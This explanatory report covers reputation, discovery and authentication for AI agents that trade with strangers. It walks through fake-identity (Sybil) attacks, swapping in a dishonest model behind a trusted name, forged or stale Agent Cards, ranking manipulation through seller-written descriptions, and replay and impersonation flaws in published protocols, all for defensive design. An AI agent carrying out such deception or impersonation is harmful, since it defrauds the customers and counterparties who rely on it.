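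This protects F's score from inflation, but it doesn't stop F from passing its 3 units on. If T measures each fake agent separately, each one can also score 3. To limit their combined influence, T has to make them share the same flow. A new hotel with no links to T's acquaintances scores 0, however honest it is, which is a serious drawback for agents that want to deal with strangers.

The scope of the impossibility results depends on how a successful attack is defined. Seuken and Parkes (2011) showed that certain strongly beneficial Sybil attacks cannot be prevented in reputation systems that meet three requirements. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* proves that this result does not hold under more rigorous definitions of benefit, and proposes requirements for resisting such attacks.

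### Making false names expensive

These results matter more for AI agents than for people because copying an agent costs almost nothing. An operator can give a second copy its own key and have the two repeatedly trade with and review each other. Even honest copies are a problem for the beta formula. If ninety travel agents run the same language model, they may all miss the same fault in H's service, so their ninety reports would provide much less evidence than ninety independent ones.

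An obvious way to deter name changes is to charge an entry fee that exceeds what an agent can gain by cheating once and starting again. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee in money is only a transfer, whereas a slow registration process wastes everyone's time. But a fee excludes honest participants who expect to gain little, such as a guesthouse that wants three bookings a year. Kamvar and colleagues suggest making newcomers solve a puzzle that only a human can solve. This works poorly for agents, because honest newcomers are software too and would need their operators to solve it.

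Even a small barrier to entry can do more harm than good. Hill and Shaw studied 136 wikis that began to require user accounts. The requirement deterred poor contributions, but good contributions fell by much more, according to Community Data Science Collective's summary of the study, *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*. The contributors were unpaid, so agents with paying customers might be less easily deterred.

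In principle, only agents that misbehave lose a deposit. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that an agent lock up money before starting a task. The customer can challenge the result within a set period by posting a matching sum. If automatic checks can't settle the dispute, a panel of human experts or AI agents decides it. Deposits still have a cost for honest newcomers, because their money is tied up. A hotel with 200 open bookings and a €300 deposit on each would need €60,000.

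Deposits don't remove the Sybil problem either. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks*, by Chitra, Penna and Schneider, studies blockchain networks in which operators pledge deposits to secure additional services. A fraudster in such a network can split its deposit among several identities and keep some of them out of an attack, or it can attack with several at once. The paper proves that no rule for confiscating deposits prevents both. The proof may not carry over to a hotel's deposit, but designers of agent deposits should check for the same trade-off.

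Identity checks directly limit the creation of fake identities. Friedman and Resnick propose a certificate that each person can get only once for each marketplace or community, and that doesn't reveal who the person is. They showed that players would choose to use such certificates and would then cooperate as much as under their real names. Makridis (2026), in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology*, argues similarly for proof of personhood, meaning evidence that an account belongs to a distinct human being, together with credentials that the holder can't transfer.

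The certificate has to belong to the agent's principal, because one person can legitimately run many agents. All of that person's agents would then share the consequences when one cheats. Honest newcomers have to go through the identity check, and anyone without acceptable documents is shut out. T also has to trust the issuer not to give the same principal more than one certificate.

Finally, a system can accept reports only from agents that can prove they did business with H. In Tomašev and colleagues' design, a customer that accepts the work signs a receipt naming the two agents, the task, the date and the specification. This blocks the 90 reports that H's operator simply made up, but not 90 bookings that the operator makes through its own fake customers. The operator is paying itself, so it loses only the marketplace's commission. If that is 2%, 90 bookings of €300 cost it €540. Whether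 this deters the fraud depends on how much H can steal with a score of 0.97. Honest newcomers can't get a first report until a customer is willing to hire them without one. The ERC-8004 registries, which hold feedback about agents on a blockchain, show how such reports work in practice.

### Letting a score unlock only so much

Tomašev and colleagues make the best case for using reputation despite all this. They distinguish reputation, an agent's public record, from trust, a private threshold each customer sets for each task. H might have an excellent record overall and still fall short of what T requires for a €5,000 group booking.

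An agent can also game a single score by accepting only easy, low-risk work. They therefore prefer a portfolio of signed credentials, each about a particular skill. A record of translating legal documents would then be a reason to trust an agent with more legal translation, but not with handling deposits. This answers part of Christianson's complaint, since T no longer has to infer one kind of reliability from another.

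The record then determines how much authority an agent gets. A little-known agent faces a cap on transaction values and mandatory oversight, and these limits loosen as its record grows. If its reputation suddenly drops, the system cancels its active tokens along the whole delegation chain. This is a milder form of paying dues, because H can do business from the first day as long as the bookings are small.

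The caps limit what a fraudster can take under each name, but not how many names they can use. Suppose ten honest bookings raise an agent's limit to €300. A fraudster who builds up 1,000 such agents can steal €300,000. The caps therefore work only if building each record costs more than the fraudster can steal with it, which again depends on the price of a name.

Another difficulty is who signs the credentials. If any agent can, Douceur's result on vouching applies, and the fraudster's agents can certify each other. In Tomašev and colleagues' example, the issuer is a reputable AI consortium, which amounts to a trust anchor. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that agents on an open network can't be assumed to share a reputation system, and may advertise abilities that nobody can verify. Tomašev and colleagues present a framework but report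 no test of it, so it is unknown how well it would resist a determined attacker.

### When the name stays and the agent changes

A reputation is useful only if past conduct predicts future conduct. People change slowly, but an operator can replace an agent's language model or rewrite its standing instructions in minutes, while the agent's name, key and score stay the same. Even if the operator means no harm, a newer model might misread cancellation policies that the old one handled well.

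Suppose H has 98 good reports and no bad ones when its operator changes the model, and the next ten bookings all go wrong. The beta formula still gives H a score of 99/110, or 0.90. To account for changes in behaviour, Jøsang and Ismail added a forgetting factor, which shrinks the weight of every old report each time a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.9, H's score falls from 0.92 before the change to 0.37 after the ten bad bookings.

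Forgetting old reports has drawbacks. At that rate, a long history never counts for more than about ten reports, so an honest agent can't score above 0.92. Bad conduct fades just as quickly, so an agent with a long record of cheating can raise its score to 0.63 with ten honest bookings. Forgetting also doesn't help the first few customers after an agent's conduct changes, because they still see the old score.

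T would do better to learn of the change in advance, through attestation. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) note in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that organisations are fairly often suspected of running a different program from the one they claim, and describe hardware and cryptographic methods of checking which program is running. With such evidence, a reputation system could attach H's score to a particular combination of model and instructions.

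But then every update would make H a newcomer again. An operator that updated its model every month would have to accept a newcomer's worse terms every month, and might delay a security fix to protect its score. If H instead keeps its score through every update, a fraudster can build a good record with a careful agent and then swap in a dishonest one.

A reasonable compromise would be to keep two records. The operator's record of honesty would carry over after an update, because the same people are still in charge, while the agent's record of competence would start again, with a lower spending limit. T could then treat an updated H better than a complete stranger, if it can verify who operates H and the operator can't easily take on a new identity.

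## How the published designs let agents find each other

Keeping separate records for H's operator and H's software works only if T can tell who the operator is and when the software has changed. T has to find H before it can do either. Since 2025, companies and standards bodies have published several designs for these tasks.

A specification shows what would happen if everyone followed it, but not what people actually do. For example, Agentic Resource Discovery, one of the designs below, lets publishers announce their agents through a file at a fixed address, a line in the site's instructions to web crawlers, a tag on a web page, or DNS records. API Evangelist, a site about programming interfaces, surveyed publishers and found one using the crawler line, one using the tag, and none using DNS records.

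Directories for agents are much older than language models. Around 2000, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body, specified a "directory facilitator", where agents registered descriptions of their services for other agents to search. Facilitators could pass searches on to one another, but FIPA warned that a facilitator could not guarantee the accuracy of what agents registered. Researchers of the same period, including Katia Sycara's group at Carnegie Mellon University, built matchmakers, which compared a request with the advertised services and returned the matching providers. The recent designs keep this basic arrangement and add web addresses and certificates.

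### Agent Cards

Under A2A, T learns about H from H's Agent Card. The A2A Project's *Agent Discovery* describes several ways for T to get the card:

- **From a fixed address.** If T knows the hotel's domain, it can fetch a file called agent-card.json from a standard folder on that site. IANA's *Well-Known URIs*, the official list of such addresses, has included this one since August 2025. Older guides give the name as agent.json, which A2A dropped in July 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, A2A's current host.
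- **From a registry.** An operator collects cards, and T searches them by skill or provider.
- **From a preset address.** T's developers write H's address into T's configuration.

T can find a hotel that nobody has told it about only through the registry, which is also the part that A2A specifies least. A2A prescribes no standard way to query a registry, so T may need separate software for each one it uses. Emergence AI cites the lack of a standard as the reason for its own registry product.

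*AI Agent Discovery* (2026), a survey of discovery methods, separates discovery before a task starts from discovery during the task, when the agent detects that it needs something. In the second case, there may be no person around to review T's choice.

Version 1.0 of A2A dates from March 2026, according to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*. The main fields of its card are:

| Field | What H's operator enters |
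|---|---|
| Name, description, version | Free text about the agent, and a version number |
| Provider | The organisation's name and website |
| Supported interfaces | Addresses where H answers, in order of preference, with the message format for each |
| Capabilities | Optional protocol features, such as sending results as they arrive |
| Security schemes | How a client must authenticate |
| Skills | Each task H offers, with a description, keywords, sample requests and accepted formats |
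| Signatures | Optional digital signatures over the card |

Everything on the card is self-declared. T can test some of it, such as the address, by trying it, but it can't test the provider's name or a skill's description that way. A signature on the card doesn't prove that these are true, because the signer may have lied. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also includes the principle that agents cooperate based on declared capabilities, without revealing their plans or tools, so T can't check the card against those.

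A registry may also return different cards to different clients, depending on their identity and permissions. A later version of *Agent Discovery* recommends this to protect sensitive details. A hotel could use it to show trade terms only to travel agencies. But it means T can't assume that other clients saw the same card.

### The Agent Name Service

The Agent Name Service (ANS) ties an agent's name to a domain and keeps a public record of its versions. The original proposal, *Agent Name Service (ANS)* (2025), combined naming and search in one directory. The second version, *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), leaves search to independent services. Its draft appeared in April 2026 and lapsed in October. According to the Linux Foundation, ANS became one of its projects on 10 November, and the specification now has seven documents.

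In the April draft, the hotel would register H as follows:

1. The hotel sends a registration authority H's domain name, a version number, at least one address where H answers, and a request for a certificate for H's public key.
2. The authority sets a challenge that only someone in control of the domain can meet, such as publishing a particular value in its DNS records. Let's Encrypt uses the same procedure.
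3. H receives two certificates. A public certificate authority issues the server certificate, which covers the domain. A private authority issues the identity certificate, which covers H's full ANS name, for example ans://v1.0.0.bookings.hotel.example.
4. The registration authority enters the registration in a transparency log, a public list designed so that outsiders can detect any change to a past entry.
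5. The hotel publishes DNS records that the authority has drawn up. They point to H's Agent Card and its log entry, and give a fingerprint of its server certificate.

Every change to H's software requires a new version number, identity certificate and log entry, while the domain and server certificate stay the same. This gives a scoring service most of what it would need to keep two separate reputation records, with the operator's history attached to the domain and the software's history attached to the version. If the domain changes hands, the registration authority must revoke the old registration so that the new owner doesn't inherit it.

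To look H up, T needs the domain, which it gets from its user or from a search service that indexes the log. T queries DNS for the domain's ANS records, keeps those for A2A, picks the highest version and fetches the card. It then chooses how much to verify. For the "Bronze" tier, T checks the server certificate. For "Silver", it also compares that certificate with the fingerprint in DNS. This method, called DANE, works only if the domain signs its DNS answers using the DNSSEC extension. For "Gold", T also checks the log.

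The log check uses a tree of digests. The log computes a digest of every entry, then a digest of each pair of digests, and so on until one digest, the root, remains. The log's operator signs the root. To show that H's entry is in the tree, the log sends T the neighbouring digests along the path from that entry to the root. T combines them with the digest of H's entry and checks whether the result matches the signed root. With n entries, the path needs about log₂ n digests, so 8 entries need 3 and a billion need about 30, which take up less than a kilobyte.

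If T can't reach the log, it falls back to Silver and records the downgrade. An attacker can therefore lower the level of checking by blocking that one connection, unless T's operator treats the downgrade as a reason to stop.

Courtney and colleagues motivate the design with the example of a company's payment agent that has to wire $50,000 to a supplier, while a fraudster waits at a look-alike domain with a valid certificate. ANS registration alone doesn't stop the fraudster, who controls the look-alike domain and can therefore register it and pass the check at every tier. Protection comes from optional extras, such as a Legal Entity Identifier, a standard code that stays the same across a company's domains. The draft leaves checks on the organisation to a separate process that applies only to some registrations.

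Courtney and colleagues' other example is a supplier that passes a security audit and then quietly changes its model. ANS requires the supplier to register a new version, but if the supplier doesn't, all the signatures remain valid. The log proves what the operator declared and when. Their paper leaves it to future work to provide evidence of what is actually running.

The tiers are also less independent than they look. Someone who hijacks hotel.example's DNS can meet the challenge, obtain new certificates and publish matching fingerprints. As written, the rule on changes of control would require the authority to revoke the real H's registration in favour of the hijacker's, though the log would preserve evidence of the switch.

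Even if the hotel does everything right, ANS can fail if its operators are breached or collude. An attacker who breaches the registration authority can approve false registrations, although each log entry identifies the machine that processed it, which helps auditors find other false ones. An attacker who breaches the log can sign a false root but can't change earlier roots that the operator has published on an outside ledger. Courtney and colleagues acknowledge that these protections fail if the operators of the registration authority and the log collude, and one company may run both. Published roots would still protect past entries, but a colluding operator could add new false ones.

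H is probably more exposed to this than T is. When T calls H, T presents its identity certificate, and H checks it against the private authority. If that authority has issued a certificate in T's name to a fraudster, H will accept the fraudster as T unless H also compares the certificate with a fingerprint T's operator has published in DNS.

Implementations may offer less than the draft describes. *Every Agent Needs a Name* (Alan Wallace, CircleID, 2026) reports that a June review by the Cloud Security Alliance found that the ANS reference implementation used mock cryptography for demonstration.

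### Agentic Resource Discovery

Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD) handles the search that ANS leaves to others. Backers including Google, Microsoft and GitHub launched it in June 2026. *Agentic Resource Discovery Specification* (Bu, Courtney and colleagues, 2026) is the draft from late May. An August revision, the *ARD Specification*, lets publishers describe their agents with terms from additional vocabularies.

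A publisher lists its agents in a catalogue file on its own site. Each entry must have an identifier, a name, a type (such as an A2A agent), and either a link to the Agent Card or the card itself. It can also include a description, keywords, claims about certification, and sample requests, ideally two to five. H's identifier might be urn:air:hotel.example:bookings:agent, with "book a double room in Lisbon" as a sample request. Registries collect these files much as search engines collect web pages.

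T sends a registry a request in ordinary language, with filters if it wants them, and gets back a list of entries scored from 0 to 100. T can also choose how far the search extends:

- The registry can query other registries itself and merge their results with its own.
- It can return its own results and refer T to other registries, leaving T to decide which to ask.
- It can search only its own index.

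Merging is convenient, but it lets the first registry choose T's other sources. Each result names the registry it came from, so T can still discard results from registries it doesn't trust.

The identifier includes the publisher's domain, so publishers don't have to apply to a central body for a name. To stop a fraudster from using the hotel's domain, the registry compares the domain in the identifier with the identity in the entry's trust manifest, a block of credentials. The registry should reject the entry unless the publisher can present a credential from that domain.

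But the trust manifest is optional. In one example in the May draft, a developer, Alice, hosts an agent on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and lists it in a catalogue on her GitHub page. The agent's identifier starts with Hugging Face's domain, and the entry has no trust manifest. A registry would have to ask Hugging Face whether the identifier belongs to Alice, and the example doesn't show how. specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* points out that even a signature on a manifest proves nothing if whoever can alter the catalogue can also alter the file holding the public key.

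Certification claims also need checking. T can filter for agents with a particular security audit, but the filter only matches the claims in each entry. In another of the draft's examples, the audit report is on the publisher's own site, so T would have to open it and confirm with the auditor that it is genuine.

An honest publisher can fail the conformance test because the drafts changed the prefix for identifiers from urn:ai to urn:air. API Evangelist found that two publishers, DataRobot and Opus, failed because they had followed the earlier text.

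### The problem with ranking descriptions

An ARD registry may convert each entry's description and sample requests into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It does the same with T's request and ranks the entries by how close their embeddings are to the request's. This lets "foreign exchange" match "forex".

Publishers can manipulate their own ranking because they write the text that determines it. Suppose H's entry reads "Guesthouse in Alfama, twelve rooms", while a fraudster with no rooms lists five sample requests that closely copy what travellers ask, including "book two nights in Lisbon". The fraudster would probably rank above H.

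Bu and colleagues state that the score measures only relevance and that nobody should treat it as a rating of trust, compliance or safety. This rule is right, but T still needs another basis for choosing. An agent that takes the top result is treating the score as a recommendation, even though the specification says it isn't one. T could have its language model compare the top ten, but the model would be reading descriptions written by the sellers, and T could again choose a seller because of a persuasive description. Measurements of manipulated cards show how large this effect can be.

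Registries could also rank services by how often agents use them. That would make the ranking a reputation system, which fake customers can inflate. Similarly, when search engines began counting links between web pages, spammers built networks of pages to supply those links.

A registry that lists only publishers it has vetted would be harder to manipulate this way, but a new guesthouse would find it harder to get listed, and T would depend on the registry's judgement and honesty. ARD doesn't specify how registries rank their listings, so a registry could sell the top places. InfoQ (2026) quotes Jennifer Marsman, an engineer at Microsoft, as expecting a range of services with different coverage, audiences and ranking methods. Competition might keep some of them honest if their customers can tell which ones are.

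### Records in DNS

Other proposals put information about agents directly into DNS. Verisign, which runs the .com directory, has proposed new record types named AIDISCA and AIINDEX. *Proposed New DNS Resource Record Types for AI Agent Discovery* (CircleID, 2026), by Sameer Thakar of Verisign and three co-authors, argues that DNS already works at internet scale and provides stable names, and that DNSSEC and DANE can protect the records and tie a name to a certificate. A separate proposal, DNS-AID, uses an existing record type to give clients connection details.

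DNSid is a narrower design in which the agent's owner publishes a single signed text record in DNS, so that others can trace the agent to someone responsible for it. Identity Digital, a domain company, developed the design and spun it out in September 2026 as a company called Known.

All of these depend on T knowing a name to look up. DNS can look up the address of bookings.hotel.example, but it wasn't built to find a quiet hotel in Lisbon with a room free on Friday. Some agents also have no domain.

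The designs differ in who can get an agent listed and in how much damage a dishonest operator could do:

| Design | Who can list an agent | What the design checks | What a dishonest operator could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Card on the agent's own site | Whoever controls the site | The site's web certificate | Claim any provider or skill |
| A2A registry | Whoever the registry admits | Left to the registry | Hide agents, alter unsigned cards, or show clients different cards |
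| ANS | Whoever controls a domain | Control of the domain, and sometimes the organisation | Issue false identity certificates and, with the log's help, give them valid log entries |
| ARD | Any publisher a registry chooses to index | That the publisher's credentials match the domain in the identifier | Leave out competitors, sell high rankings or skip the domain check |
| DNS records | Whoever controls a domain | DNSSEC signatures, if the domain uses them | Redirect the domain and replace its records, if the operator is the domain's registrar or registry |

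The last row also applies to ANS and ARD, since both rely on domains.

### Who should run the root

Agents rely heavily on whoever hands out names or vouches for those names, so the companies involved have reason to want that role. GoDaddy, where ANS began, sells domains, and Identity Digital and Verisign run the directories behind domain endings. Wallace points to this commercial interest in the full title of the CircleID article, "Every Agent Needs a Name, and the Domain Industry Would Like to Sell It".

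ANS's supporters reply that no company controls the standard. When the Linux Foundation took on the project, its head, Jim Zemlin, pointed to the foundation's "neutral governance". Eleven organisations support ANS, including Cisco, Cloudflare and Salesforce, and under the April draft, anyone can run a registration authority, a log or a search service.

This answers only part of the charge. The foundation's governance determines who can change the specification, but every ANS agent still needs a domain. But the commercial gain may be modest, because a hotel with a website can put any number of agents under its existing domain at no extra cost. New domain sales would come mostly from operators without a domain. The private authority that issues the identity certificates seems a bigger concern, because whoever runs it can vouch for any agent. The draft leaves fees, disputes and the management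 of that authority's root to a later paper.

Platform companies could take the role instead. Google's *Announcing the Agentic Resource Discovery specification* describes the company's Agent Registry, which assigns unique names, controls which outside services a customer's agents may contact, and locks the versions of the tools they use. A platform can check publishers through their accounts and remove the bad ones quickly. But a hotel that loses its listing on a large platform could lose much of its business. The specification allows many registries, but most searches could still go to two or three of them.

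A ledger, such as the blockchain behind the ERC-8004 registries, has no single owner who can refuse or delete an entry. But anyone who pays the transaction fee can add an entry, so T still needs other evidence that an entry belongs to the hotel. ANS uses ledgers for the smaller job of witnessing the log, which suits them better.

Reid and colleagues preferred a free public issuer like Let's Encrypt. H can already get a free server certificate, but it can't get its ANS identity certificate the same way, because the rules for publicly trusted web certificates don't permit names in the ans:// format. A free issuer for agents would therefore need its own root key, and the makers of agent software would have to agree to accept it. Issuing certificates automatically costs little, but getting software makers to accept the key would be harder, and checking who runs each agent would cost more.

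### What the IETF has agreed to standardise

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has taken up part of the problem. Supporters of an effort called Discovery of Agents With Names (DAWN) met in Vienna on 21 July 2026 to argue for forming a working group. Attendees disagreed about almost everything, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026).

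Some participants wanted to drop internet-wide discovery. Jonathan Rosenberg called it unsolvable and proposed working on discovery within a single organisation instead. Eric Rescorla said that discovery inside an organisation and across the internet were totally different problems, and that it was far too early to ask whether to use DNS. Stephen Farrell doubted that DNS could handle a query such as a search for an MRI scan. Steven Mih, who builds such systems, asked the group to support agents without domains.

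They also disagreed about trust. Usama Sardar argued that leaving it out made little sense, since some agents found on the open internet would be malicious. Jari Arkko preferred to start with discovery from a party the client already knows and trusts. At the end, Éric Vyncke, the IETF director responsible, was still unsure whether a working group would follow.

The charter in the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) had been approved by 22 October, and the group it sets up is now active. The group will specify how a client gets basic public information about an agent, such as its type, its address and the protocol it uses. The charter covers discovery on a local network, within an organisation, and across the internet between cooperating parties that already have a trust relationship. The group will consider DNS but doesn't have to use it.

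The charter excludes searching the wider internet, ranking, managing agents' identities, and evaluating trust beyond the secure exchange of discovery information. The IETF's next meeting, in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November, came less than a month after the charter was approved, and the group still had to produce its architecture and protocol documents. Those documents could eventually give T a standard way to find the agents of a hotel chain it already works with. The charter does not cover a traveller whose agent has never heard of H, although a later charter could.

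## How two agents prove who they are to each other

T now has an address for H, from an Agent Card or a registry. Before T sends the traveller's details there, it needs evidence that the agent answering is H, and H needs the same kind of evidence about T. Suppose each has a certificate from an issuer the other accepts. A sound exchange would go as follows:

1. T sends H a fresh random number and a one-time public value, which it computes from a secret it has just generated and will soon delete.
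2. H replies with its own random number, its own one-time public value and its certificate.
3. H signs everything the two have sent so far. T checks H's certificate against its trust anchors, then checks the signature using the public key in the certificate.
4. T sends its certificate and signs the whole exchange, including H's certificate. H makes the same checks.
5. Each side combines its one-time secret with the other's public value. This calculation, known as a Diffie–Hellman exchange, gives both the same number, which an eavesdropper can't feasibly compute from the public values. Both derive a session key from it and use that key to protect all later messages.

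Each part stops a different attack:

- **Replay.** A fraudster who recorded yesterday's exchange has H's signature over yesterday's random numbers, and T chose a new one today.
- **Impersonation.** Anyone can send a copy of H's certificate, but only the holder of H's secret key can sign today's exchange.
- **Interception.** A fraudster between T and H could try to replace the one-time values, so as to share one key with T and another with H. The signatures cover those values, so the checks would fail.
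- **Relaying.** Suppose T starts an honest exchange with a fraudster's agent, F, which passes T's signature on to H in order to pose as T. H rejects the signature because T signed an exchange containing F's certificate.

### Mutual TLS

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure web addresses, normally authenticates only the site. In mutual TLS, the site also asks the client for a certificate. TLS 1.3 follows the steps above closely. T and H exchange random numbers and one-time values in their first messages and encrypt everything after that, so an eavesdropper can't see either certificate. Each side signs a digest of the conversation so far and adds a check value that shows it has derived the same keys. Both sides then delete their one-time secrets, so a thief who later steals H's long-term key can't decrypt recordings of past conversations.

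The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires encrypted connections in production and recommends TLS 1.3 or later. T should check H's certificate, and H must authenticate every request using a method listed on H's card. But T has to obtain the credential for that method outside A2A. Companies with a contract can arrange this in advance, but T and H have no contract. T can therefore check H's identity with an ordinary web certificate, but it is harder for T to prove its own identity to H.

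### Signed Agent Cards

TLS protects a card in transit from the server T contacts. If that server is a registry, T also needs to know that the registry hasn't altered the card. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, a guide to one agent framework, an altered card could send T's calls to another host, drop an authentication requirement, or advertise abilities H lacks.

A card is a JSON file, and JSON allows many ways of writing the same content. Reordering two fields changes nothing for the reader but gives a completely different digest, so a signature would fail for no good reason. H's operator therefore puts the card into a standard, or canonical, form before signing it:

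1. It removes any existing signatures, along with optional fields that nobody has set.
2. It sorts the remaining fields by name and strips out unnecessary spaces. For example, `{"version": "1.2", "name": "Hotel H"}` becomes `{"name":"Hotel H","version":"1.2"}`.
3. It writes a short header that identifies the algorithm and the key, and may give a web address for the public key.
4. It signs the header and the card together, and attaches the signature to the card.

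T fetches the public key, puts the card it received into the same canonical form and checks the signature.

The value of this check depends on where T gets the key. The key's address is in the header, which was written by whoever signed the card. A fraudster can copy H's card, change the address where H answers, put the address of their own key in the header and sign the result with that key. The signature will be valid, so T has to confirm separately that the key is the hotel's, perhaps by requiring the key's address to be on the hotel's domain. Ghumare (2026) similarly says in *A2A v1.0* that signing protects a card's integrity, but the developer still has to decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

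With the right key, the signature proves that the hotel published this card and that nobody has altered it. The hotel may still have lied about H's skills. The card may also be out of date, because the header doesn't have to include a date and an old card remains valid as long as its key does. A dishonest registry could serve last year's card, with an address that the hotel has given up and someone else has taken over.

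Under version 1.0 of A2A, publishers "may" sign their cards, and clients "should" verify at least one signature before trusting a card. In AG2, developers have to turn on signing and checking separately. If a client accepts unsigned cards, an attacker can get around the check by removing the signature.

### Software, instance, operator or principal

A successful check shows that the other side holds a particular key, but the key might belong to a piece of software, one running copy of it, the company operating it, or the person it acts for. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, reports that participants at the IETF's November meeting discussed how loosely existing standards distinguish software from its running copies. Her example is an agent that creates a subagent for part of a task. If T starts a subagent to compare prices, it isn't obvious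 whether H should recognise T or the subagent.

**Workload identity** names programs by their role inside an organisation. Under SPIFFE, an open standard, the hotel would run an identity service that checks how each program was started, then gives it a short-lived certificate with a name such as spiffe://hotel.example/bookings. *Workload Identity in a Multi System Environment (WIMSE) Architecture* (Salowey, Rosomakho and Tschofenig, 2026), a draft from the IETF's WIMSE working group, defines a workload as software running for a specific purpose, possibly as several instances. Fifty copies of H could therefore share one name. *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (Campbell, Salowey and colleagues, 2026) requires a workload to prove that it holds the private key matching its credential, so a copied credential is useless by itself.

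Some engineers think agents need little more than this. The minutes of a June WIMSE meeting (IETF (2026)) record the view that agents are workloads, and a complaint that people tend to invent new "AI" protocols. A March draft also combines existing standards. The certificate vendor SecureW2 describes it in *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, but despite that title, the draft is only a proposal. The approach suits agents within one company or among partners. It is less useful for strangers, because T would first have to accept the hotel's identity service as an issuer.

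**Web Bot Auth**, described in the September draft *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), requires no earlier relationship between an agent and a site. T signs each web request and includes the address where its operator publishes T's public keys. H fetches the keys and checks the signature. The address serves as T's name, so the operator can replace a key without losing T's history. The signature is part of the request, so it survives proxies between T and H. T can check H's identity through H's web certificate, which also requires no prior arrangement.

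The signature only has to cover the site's name or the full web address, though. If it covers just the name, it is valid for any request to that site until it expires, and the draft recommends a limit of 24 hours. Someone who sees T's price request could reuse the signature to request a booking. For anything involving money, T should also sign the page address and a digest of the message, and H should require a fresh random number.

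If H stores public keys by their identifiers alone, a fraudster could impersonate T. The fraudster could get H to store the fraudster's key, then sign a request with that key while giving T's address. H would find the key in its store and attribute the request to T without consulting T's operator. Meunier and Major therefore require H to look up the address and key as a pair. They define no way to revoke a key, so if T's operator removes a stolen one, H may go on accepting it until H refreshes its copy. That could take a day with the settings in the draft's example.

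Even a perfect check shows only that someone with a key from that address signed the message. It doesn't identify the operator or show that the agent is harmless or authorised. A misbehaving agent can also move to a new address and get a new name as easily as in Friedman and Resnick's model.

**A key in DNS** ties an agent to a domain. In Agent Community's *PKA Endpoint Proof*, the domain's owner publishes a public key in DNS, and the agent signs a random number from the client. In the basic version, a fraudster could publish H's address and public key under lisbon-deals.example. H would pass the test because it holds the matching private key, and T would believe that H works for lisbon-deals.example. An optional extension fixes this by having T state which domain it looked up, so that H can confirm or refuse the connection.

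**Decentralised identifiers** (DIDs) are names that lead to a public key without requiring a central issuer. Some kinds use a domain or a ledger, and others are derived from the key itself. A DID alone shows only that T is dealing with the same key holder as before. To learn who that holder is, T needs verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about the holder of a DID. A tourism board might certify that a certain DID belongs to a licensed hotel. T checks the board's signature and asks H to prove that it controls the DID. If H is a stranger, T still has to trust the board, just as it has to trust the issuer of a certificate.

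| Method | Software | Running instance | Operator | Principal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web certificate | No | No | Whoever controls the domain | No |
| Workload identity | Its role, as the operator defines it | Only if each copy has its own name | The organisation that runs the identity service | No |
| Web Bot Auth | No | No | Whoever controls the key's address | No |
| Key in DNS | No | No | Whoever controls the domain | No |
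| DID with credentials | If a credential covers it | If a credential covers it | If a credential covers it | If a credential covers it |

A "No" entry means the method does not guarantee that property. An operator could still put a person's name in a domain, or give every copy of an agent its own address.

### Proving what code is running

H's operator can keep any of these names while replacing the software behind it. Hardware attestation gives T evidence about the software. It uses processors with a protected area that even the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. When H's software loads there, the processor computes a digest of it, called a measurement. T sends a random number, and the processor signs it together with the measurement and H's public key. The signing key traces back to the chip's maker. T checks the maker's certificate and compares the measurement with those it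 accepts. T also checks that H used the same public key in the handshake, because otherwise H could pass along evidence from another machine that runs accepted software.

A March proposal on the IETF's list of WIMSE documents would put attestation evidence inside workload identity tokens, so T could eventually receive both together.

A measurement is useful to T only if someone has examined the software that produces it. Few hotels will publish their agent's code, so T would probably rely on an auditor's list of approved measurements. The measurement may also leave out the most important part, the model that answers. If H sends its text to a model company's servers, the evidence covers only the program that sends the text.

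Even if the evidence covers the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, the same weights can produce an agent that books rooms helpfully or one that lies persistently, depending on the instructions. The processor can also measure the operator's standing instructions, but not the guest reviews and messages that arrive later. An auditor can test the weights on thousands of conversations and still miss a conversation that goes wrong.

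Attestation can show that H is still running the version an auditor tested, so T doesn't have to take the operator's word for it.

### InterSAGE, a worked example

*InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) combines several of these ideas in one protocol. Each agent has an Agent Identity Card, separate from its A2A card, that covers its developer, its code, its operator and the setting in which it runs. A Global Agent Registry checks these details and signs the card, which contains the agent's identifier, its public key and the maximum permissions it can ever have. A separate trusted component, the kernel, holds the secret key, so an attacker who takes control of the agent's language model can't copy the key.

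When T contacts H, the protocol works like this:

1. T's kernel checks both cards with the registry, including whether either has expired or been revoked.
2. It generates a random number, signs it, and sends the number and signature to H's kernel.
3. H's kernel checks the signature, then signs a random number of its own and sends that back.
4. The kernels limit the session to permissions that appear on both cards and that H's own policy allows.
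5. They compute a shared secret from the two random numbers and the two signatures, and each issues a session token.

The published steps don't rule out replay, although Zou and colleagues argue that it is impossible because each random number works only once and expires after 60 seconds. Each kernel signs only its own number, whereas in TLS each side's signature also covers the other side's number. H's signature therefore doesn't show that H was answering T, and T would need another way to detect an old signature. T's signature also doesn't specify whom T meant to contact, so a dishonest agent that T approached could pass it on to someone else.

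The shared secret is a bigger problem, because all four of its inputs cross the network and anyone who can read the exchange can compute it. Zou and colleagues assume an attacker who can intercept messages on every network path. Running the exchange inside TLS would hide the values from outsiders, but a dishonest agent at the other end would still see them. The standard remedy is for each side to sign both numbers and both names, and to derive the secret from a Diffie–Hellman exchange.

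The four-part identity also depends more on the registry than the paper suggests. Zou and colleagues write that each part has its own independently verifiable signature, but their formula for the card contains only the registry's signature. They assume the registry is honest and its root key is safe, and acknowledge that a compromise would be catastrophic. The registry checks the code's digest when it issues the card, so the handshake would still succeed if H's operator changed the model the next day.

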